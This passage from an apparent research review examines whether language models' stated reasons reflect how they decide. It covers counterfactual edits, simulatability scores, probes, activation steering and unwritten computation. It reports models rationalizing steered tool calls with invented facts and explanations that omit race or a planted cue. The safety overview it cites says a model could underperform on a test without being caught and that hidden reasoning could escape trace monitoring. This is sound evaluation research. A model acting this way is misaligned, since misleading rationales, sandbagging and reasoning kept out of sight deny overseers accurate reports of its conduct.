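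Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested both requirements on seven models, using problems small enough that they could test every possible input. In one, the model guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Asking about all 1,920 possible combinations let the researchers find the smallest change that would flip each answer.

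When the models were asked for any change that would flip the answer, 97% of their suggestions on the income problem worked, but the changes were often far larger than needed. For example, when asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house the problem allowed in 46% of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest change instead, only 36% of their income suggestions worked. Across all three problems, the models found the smallest working change about 15% of the time.

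Instability in the model's answers does not seem to explain most of these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. They also read 30 traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model measured distances correctly but described the classifier as if it were another system, and never predicted what it would decide itself. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

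*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Ten models tried to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classifications would change. On reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between success and a model's general ability.

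The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A model can flip a review that calls a film dull and predictable by writing "engaging" and "enjoyable" instead. Almost any reader would then call the review positive, so the model can make this edit just by knowing English. It needs much more self-knowledge to find the exact age at which its own guess about income changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked.

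In one version of the experiment, the model first listed the words it said had caused its classification, then edited only those. The edits were usually smaller and closer to the evidence human annotators had marked, but they didn't reliably change the classification more often. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate for changing the classification of film reviews fell from 94% to 83%, so stating a reason first made the edits look more sensible but left them a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

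### When the choice changes, and when it doesn't

A changed choice shows that the model is sensitive to the edit, but not that the stated reason played a part in the original trace. Each of Rastogi's reruns was a new decision, made without the model's earlier complaint in the input, and five of the six models don't write a trace before answering. A reasoning model would write a new trace about the edited input, and the added sentence might give it a reason it didn't have before.

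An added fact can also change the model's choice even if its absence wasn't the original reason. If the auditor gave Lindqvist ten more years as a warehouse supervisor, the model might well switch, but it may not have rejected Lindqvist for lacking them. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences control for the effect of adding text, but not for the effect of adding something useful. A further control would add a helpful fact that the model hadn't named. If the named fact changes the choice no more often than this one does, the fact in the rationale has no special influence.

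*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues more broadly that tests of this kind compare a model's outputs with each other, and so measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. This objection is serious if the aim is to learn about the trace or the underlying computation. It matters less if the aim is to learn what the choice depends on, because that dependence has to show up in the model's behaviour.

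An unchanged choice is just as easy to misread. For example, the expiring licence and the late start might each be enough for the model to reject Lindqvist.

| Edit to Lindqvist's application | Choice |
|---|---|
| None | Okafor |
| Licence extended | Okafor |
| Earlier start date | Okafor |
| Licence extended and earlier start date | Lindqvist |

If a model gives two reasons for its decision on an application and either is enough by itself, an auditor who changes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing the reasons together as well as separately avoids this mistake, but testing every combination of five reasons would require 32 versions of the application.

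The explanation given with the new choice can help too. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to alter whatever a model's explanation had cited. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can reasonably give the same answer after the headlights are removed, but it should no longer cite them. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an answer and an explanation that both fitted the edited picture about 60% of the time. Some failures may come from misreading the picture. Ding and colleagues take a pass to mean only that the test found no inconsistency.

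The same check works on the hiring case. If the auditor extends Lindqvist's licence and the model still picks Okafor but now gives only the start date as its reason, both original reasons may have been genuine. If the model still cites the expiring licence, that reason is now false, and the auditor should doubt that it was the reason the first time.

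## Predicting a model's other choices from its stated reason

Editing Lindqvist's licence tests one part of one rationale. The auditor can also test whether the whole rationale helps an observer predict the model's other choices. Suppose the observer knows that the model picked Okafor over Lindqvist, reads two similar applications for a post at another warehouse, and guesses which applicant the model will pick. The observer then reads the model's reason, that Okafor has a current forklift licence and can start in a fortnight, and guesses again. If, over many cases, the second guess is right more often than the first, the rationales contain information about how the model chooses.

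Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other choices. An explanation can be highly simulatable even if the rule it describes is a poor one. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes simulatability as a training objective, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor rule, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone who reads it can predict that the model will refuse questions about bath bombs.

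Jacovi and Goldberg objected to judging explanations by how much they help people, because an explanation can help by giving away the answer. Simulatability tests avoid the simplest form of this problem, since the observer predicts a choice other than the one the model explained. But an explanation can still help the observer for reasons that have little to do with the model that wrote it.

### Bacon and pork belly

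Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations in ordinary language. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork, including bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct, but it would lead a reader to predict the second answer wrongly.

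Language models wrote ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation, and human annotators decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision was the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. Random guessing would score 50%. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards.

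Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, although the annotators' plausibility ratings did correlate with each other (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more accurate.

The study didn't include a comparison without the explanation. Someone told only that GPT-4 thinks a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca might make the same guess about pork belly, so a precision of 84% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. When Chen and colleagues made a model defend answers it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. The measure can therefore detect a bad explanation, but this doesn't show that a good one adds anything to the answer alone.

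### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had each observer predict every choice twice, without the explanation and with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. They divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

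Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's hiring choices correctly without its rationales and 79% with them. The NSG is

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = \frac{0.09}{0.30} = 0.30$$

A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30, because errors fall by 30% in both cases. An NSG of 1 means the observer made no errors with the explanations, and a negative NSG means the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

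Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, the task was to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each pair from the first six consisted of two existing records that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the odd combinations that artificial edits can produce, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. It also lets two features change together, unlike tests that edit one stated factor. Four of the five language models used as observers were also among the 18.

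The explanations helped observers predict the choices of all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the absolute gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of pairs for which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
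|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models did badly, but beyond a modest size, bigger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, had the highest NSG.

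NSG depended more on the subject of the questions than on the model. It averaged 42.8% for predictions about diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, several models' explanations made observers' predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%. Two models also had low gains, of 2.9% and 9.4%, on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes. These results agree with Matton and colleagues' finding that explanations leave out influences such as wealth and gender, and they suggest that rationales may be a poor way to find prejudice.

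The results are more encouraging than those of Mayne's earlier study, in which models usually failed to find the smallest edit that would flip their own answers, but the new test is also easier to pass. An explanation that correctly names the main factors will improve an observer's guesses even if the model cannot locate its threshold.

These explanations also had advantages that many stored rationales lack. The model was asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, and it wrote them in the same response as its answer. In randomly chosen cases, the explanation came first and could have influenced the answer. The auditor's one-sentence reason comes from a separate call after the choice, a setup Mayne and colleagues didn't test.

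### A principle that failed when the genders changed

In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it will hit a barrier and kill its passengers, who are two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve.

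The men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle against actively causing harm. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either reversal, though it is less likely to explain both. Whatever the cause, a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The label is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require any observer to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

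Another of their examples is closer to an ordinary audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 a year, mainly because of her job. It predicted that an otherwise identical Black, divorced woman did not. Its explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but didn't mention race or marital status. Because both had changed, the example can't show which mattered.

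In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the difficulty of describing how the model used the relevant features, rather than from an attempt to hide bias. This is reasonable for the failures they could measure, but their count could easily miss small biases like those Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring.

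Even a perfect explanation would not have prevented some errors, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the score of an observer who always predicted the model's most common answer to each question. This observer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with the measured 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

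A faithful explanation can also fail this test. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had chosen between them arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it couldn't help anyone predict the next choice.

Rationales can, on average, carry information about how a model decides without any single rationale being safe to rely on. In the invented example, the rationales raised the observer's accuracy from 70 correct predictions in 100 to 79. They might have corrected nine errors and caused none, or corrected fifteen and caused six. In the second case, six rationales turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, and their wording might not have distinguished them from the rest.

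Explanations helped observers more when models reported high confidence in their answers, raising observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points when models reported low confidence. However, models reported low confidence in only about 2% of cases, so readers would rarely get this warning.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

The gains might have had nothing to do with self-knowledge. Any competent explanation of why an employee is likely to leave, regardless of which model wrote it, could help an observer think about the next employee. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They also excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

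| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations | Advantage of its own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped more. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet 4.5's was that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second case, the woman had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second answer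 correctly when they had that model's own explanation, but all five were wrong about both models when the explanations were swapped.

This example is unusually clear. In the table, explanations from models in other families produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so another capable model could supply most of the useful information after seeing only the case and the answer. A rationale can help an observer a good deal even when it is mostly a sensible discussion of the subject.

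The smaller part that was specific to the model can't all come from reading a reasoning trace, because the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own explanations had an advantage of 3.4 points over GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2's had an advantage of 8.9 points over Claude's, though the second figure is imprecise. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves.

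A stated reason could help predict a model's other choices even if the model can't observe its own reasoning. A model that gives a lot of weight to length of service will probably both decide by it and write about it, without any access to its earlier computation. And when the explanation came before the answer, a model without a reasoning trace was in effect reasoning in the explanation. The information is just as useful to an observer in either case, but "self-knowledge" may be too strong a term for it.

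If shared habits cause the advantage, a separate call to the same model should keep some of it, and a call to a different model should lose it. That would be a reason to get the rationale from the model that made the choice whenever its settings allow.

### Short explanations and full traces

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Mayne and colleagues gave observers the Qwen 3 models' full reasoning traces instead of their explanations. The traces also improved predictions, consistent with the main result. But the explanations consistently helped more, even though they averaged 135 words and the traces averaged 722. The researchers suggest this is because the models were prompted to give the important features in their explanations, and observers may have struggled to find those features in the longer traces.

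This is a point in favour of explanations, but it doesn't make them accurate reports of the traces. In the hundred hiring runs, the fresh call always gave "experience" as the reason, though it had no access to the traces. If experience usually did decide the model's choices, that rationale would still help an observer predict which of two new applicants the model would pick. A rationale can therefore have a high NSG without describing anything in the trace.

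*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the opposite pattern for length. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table gives the rise in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Text given to the observer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
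|---|---|---|---|
| Concise explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The passage's most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The concise explanation is the closest in these studies to a typical stored rationale, and it added only about 3 to 4 points. The last two rows also suggest that smooth wording can make an explanation less useful. Hong and Roth identified the influential evidence by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Quoting the most influential sentence helped a lot, but most of the benefit disappeared when another model rewrote the evidence as one smooth sentence.

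Much of the benefit of the step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage. In one case, the observer first predicted that the model would give a founding date for an Office of Eastern Medicine. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the observer then correctly predicted that the model would give no date. The observer also had the passage, so it could have found this without the reasoning. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still added an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of what it added for Llama.

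The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether longer explanations are better. The Qwen 3 explanations were detailed and came with a list of factors, while the concise ones in the second study only had to justify an answer from the passage. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors who want useful rationales should ask for more than a sentence.

### How much depends on the observer

Mayne and colleagues found that, without explanations, observers predicted that the model would change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. With explanations, these rates fell to between 12% and 20%. Some of the measured gain therefore came from fewer false predictions that an edit would change the answer.

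Stronger observers also gained less from the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 11 or 12 points for the other three. The difference remains after normalizing, since these figures give an NSG of about 23% for the two stronger observers and 33% to 36% for the rest. The same rationales would presumably score even lower with today's best models as observers.

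An observer can also predict a model's choices well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without having seen how it worked.

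Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. To explain the class "dentist", one method gave words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and another gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". On a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, observers had the same average score with either method. A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is uninformative, because the observer may have ignored it. Poché and colleagues used fairly small observers that didn't reason before answering, and more capable ones may make better use of explanations. They recommend testing on many cases the classifier got wrong. For the hiring model, that would mean choices that a sensible recruiter wouldn't have made.

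People may benefit much less than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they could read its explanations. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

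In the same study, weak language models acting as judges gained about 30 points and strong ones about 15. These gains aren't comparable with the human one, because the model judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, largely because it attempted 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

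Some volunteers did worse after reading an explanation. One had correctly predicted an answer about police officers, then read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and switched to the wrong answer. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's answer. The rise in confidence is the most troubling result for an audit, because readers who feel much surer but are hardly more accurate are less likely to check.

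### Fluent self-criticism

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about a model's rationale even when the model admits a fault. Six models read three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and hedged, while the man wanted season tickets for ice hockey. After each attempt, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led to its choices.

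The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions that gave the models no information about where the texts came from. The last column also covers sessions with two other versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
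| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The amount of self-criticism in a model's explanations was a poor guide to the quality of its judgement. Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, but its explanations were by far the most self-critical, and 108 of the 114 opened by thanking the user. Comparing it with Claude Fable 5 isn't quite fair, because a model that is usually wrong has more errors to acknowledge. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it was wrong about as often, yet its explanations hardly ever mentioned stereotypes.

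Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a report of the process behind the judgement. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. It used only three texts and counted a word stem without checking how each explanation used it. More importantly, the confession may be correct, because a model can stereotype people, judge badly as a result, and then report this accurately. Each session also started afresh, so the model couldn't apply its diagnosis to another attempt.

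A prediction test could help distinguish an accurate explanation from one that only reads well. In some explanations, DeepSeek V4 reported treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. If it does judge age this way, someone who has read that explanation should get better at predicting the ages it assigns to new pieces of writing.

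## Measuring the decision inside the network

The tests described so far change a model's input or compare its outputs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also record its internal activity while it answers. Researchers have used such recordings to find out how early a model's choice can be read from that activity, and whether the model draws on whatever produced the choice when it writes its explanation.

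### Probes and steering

At every token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from such a list. Take the choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and answering directly. Researchers can record the activity at the same point in many requests, note what the model went on to do, and average the lists for each outcome. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

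$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}$$

The further a new list lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to call a tool.

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, which average (3, 1) before a tool call and (1, 1) before a direct answer. Then $v$ is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new request with activity (2.8, 5) looks like a coming tool call because 2.8 is closer to 3 than to 1.

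A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains information that predicts the choice, but the network may not be using that information. For example, if questions about the weather nearly always lead to a tool call, a probe could predict the call accurately just by detecting the subject of the request.

Activation steering tests for cause by editing the activity while the model runs. If $h$ is the original activity and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the edit, the new activity is

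$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = -1$, the activity (2.8, 5) becomes (0.8, 5). If the model now answers directly, the direction can influence the choice. But a large edit in any direction can damage the network, and a damaged model that is only guessing between two options will reverse about half its answers. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with equally large edits in other directions. Even then, steering shows the effect of editing the activity along the direction, which may differ from the direction's effect in the original run.

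### Choices that are readable early

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied both methods to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. None was a reasoning model, but all were prompted to think step by step before answering yes-or-no questions. The probe read the activity at the last token before this written reasoning began. Its score, AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

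| Task | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with them | Probe's AUC before the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was almost perfectly readable in advance on the two tasks where written steps hardly helped. It was least readable on logic, where written steps helped most. The other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78 on logic.

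Steering along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than steering in random directions of the same size. Some steered models invented facts to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the written steps didn't produce the answer. However, the steering continued while the model gave its answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". In a smaller test on one reasoning model, probes had some success but steering had little.

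*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on whether to call a tool. In both question sets, When2Call and BFCL, some requests needed a tool and others had no suitable tool available. Before the model wrote the first token of its trace, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

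They then steered 100 cases in each direction. The table gives the share of decisions that reversed at the highest strength.

| Model and test | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced | The same two figures with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% | 18% and 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% | 20% and 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% | Not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% | Not available |

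The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest figure in these detailed results is 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect wasn't just general damage.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its trace again noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of those, they found that it had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call.

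A person reading such a trace would find a reason for the tool call, but the researchers had actually caused the call by steering the network. This is good evidence that a trace can rationalize a decision. It is weaker evidence that traces normally do so, because nobody normally steers the network while it reasons. The steering also continued while the model wrote its trace, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the early decision.

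A third method needs no access to the network's activity. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning trace after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This produced a series of answers, from the one the model would give with no reasoning to its final one. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change.

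The 32% figure appears to leave out brief changes that the model soon reversed. Including them would raise it to about 37%. More importantly, the figure is an average, and the results differ widely between tasks. The next table gives the share of questions on which the provisional answer never changed, even briefly.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
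| Mathematics with numerical answers | 19.4% | 9.9% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |

"Decide early" describes tool choice fairly well but not mathematics, where most answers changed at least once. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied only tool choice, so their results may come from a type of task in which answers change unusually little during reasoning. None of these studies tested a judgement like the one between Okafor and Lindqvist.

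### Why the later reasoning may still matter

Reasoning can be quite useful even when the model's provisional answer stays the same. On the multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option. If that option's probability rises from 40% to 95% during a trace, their record shows no change, even though the model has become much less likely to choose another option.

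The text after the last change may also be necessary, because a model can check its answer and find no mistake. Datta and colleagues put this text at about half of all reasoning tokens and call it potentially redundant. A recruiter who reads ten applications in random order, keeping track of the best one so far, would produce a similar figure. The best application is equally likely to be in any position, so on average it comes at position 5.5, and 45% of the reading happens after the recruiter's last change of mind. The recruiter still had to read those applications, because any of them could have been better.

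Datta and colleagues have direct evidence that some of this text is unnecessary. They trained a probe to predict when Qwen3-4B's answer had reached its final value and stopped the trace there. This saved about 500 tokens a question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The savings are worthwhile for someone paying for tokens, but an auditor can't tell in advance which questions need the later reasoning.

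An early preference can also be easy to overturn. On the anachronism task, where the probe was nearly perfect, replacing the model's written steps with misleading ones reversed more than half of the answers in every model. Removing the steps usually reversed few answers. So the models mostly didn't need the steps to reach their answers, but they often followed misleading ones, much as Hao and colleagues' models followed the reasons inserted into their traces.

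Two of Esakkiraja and colleagues' results suggest that the trace does affect the decision. The probe's accuracy fell sharply about 5% of the way into the trace and recovered by the end, which would be odd if the decision had been fixed from the start. Steering also reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on than with it off. If the trace had no effect on the decision, turning it off should have made little difference. This comparison is imperfect because a run with a trace contains more tokens and so received more edits.

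A more basic limitation for the auditor is that a probe would show which candidate the model already leaned towards, but not why. If it read "Okafor" before the trace began, the lean could have come from the forklift licence, the famous employer or the order of the applications. To find out, the auditor would still have to change each of these again, this time watching the probe's reading instead of the choice.

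### Computation with no written steps

A model can also do useful computation that never appears in the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems and required an immediate answer. In one condition, they placed filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them. The prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format.

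| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

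Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 30 points on arithmetic, the largest gain. But Baherwani and colleagues couldn't themselves insert the filler into its answers, and they warn that selection effects may distort the figure.

One possible explanation is that the additional filler tokens let the network's layers do more calculations in parallel. But a fixed sequence can't carry intermediate results back to the early layers as written reasoning does, so it shouldn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps.

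The evidence for extra working space is mixed. Counting as filler didn't help Qwen3-235B, but some other fillers did. When the model had to count the variables in a piece of code, a list of animal names helped more than Fibonacci numbers, and a probe could read the correct answer more accurately from the activity over the animal names. But on multiplication without solved examples, some of the gain remained even when Baherwani and colleagues kept information in the question from reaching the filler tokens. That remaining gain can't have come from work on the problem at those tokens. It may have come from something else, such as a change in how the network distributed its attention.

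The scores without filler are simpler evidence of unwritten computation. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 71.8% of the time without writing any steps, even though working out such a product takes many operations.

Any claim that a current model's trace must contain its reasoning depends on how much the model can do without a trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives no measurement of this. It does report that Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to perform badly on a test without being caught, it could do so. OpenAI found no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, so it expects the risk of evasion to be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

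Outside estimates suggest this category is no longer small. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the model's time horizon without a trace, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based only on mathematics, is 30 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

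The estimate is rough because the tests have become too easy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Results on puzzles and mathematics also don't translate directly into judgements about people. Still, a recruiter could compare two short applications in well under half an hour, so a model with this ability might not need a trace to choose between them. METR's argument that complex reasoning has to pass through the text would then offer little reassurance about hiring, even if it still held for longer tasks.

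### Whether an explanation uses the cause it leaves out

The experiments above concern the computation that makes a choice. A later explanation comes from a second computation, which may or may not use the same information. Suppose the line about the regional director leads the model to pick Okafor, and the model then explains its choice by citing experience. The second computation may have produced a likely reason from the applications alone. Or the director's wishes may have affected the explanation, for instance by making the argument for Okafor firmer, even though the explanation doesn't mention the director.

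Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that both accounts predict the same omission, so collecting more explanations that leave out the cause can't decide between them. The paper proposes a test of the network's internal activity, with a strict rule for what counts as a positive result.

The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)," where X was always wrong. A new turn followed with the prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model could write up to 48 tokens with reasoning off. The resulting explanation is close to a typical stored rationale, except that the model still had the whole conversation in its input.

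The main test has four steps.

1. Find directions in the network's activity that encode which option the expert named.
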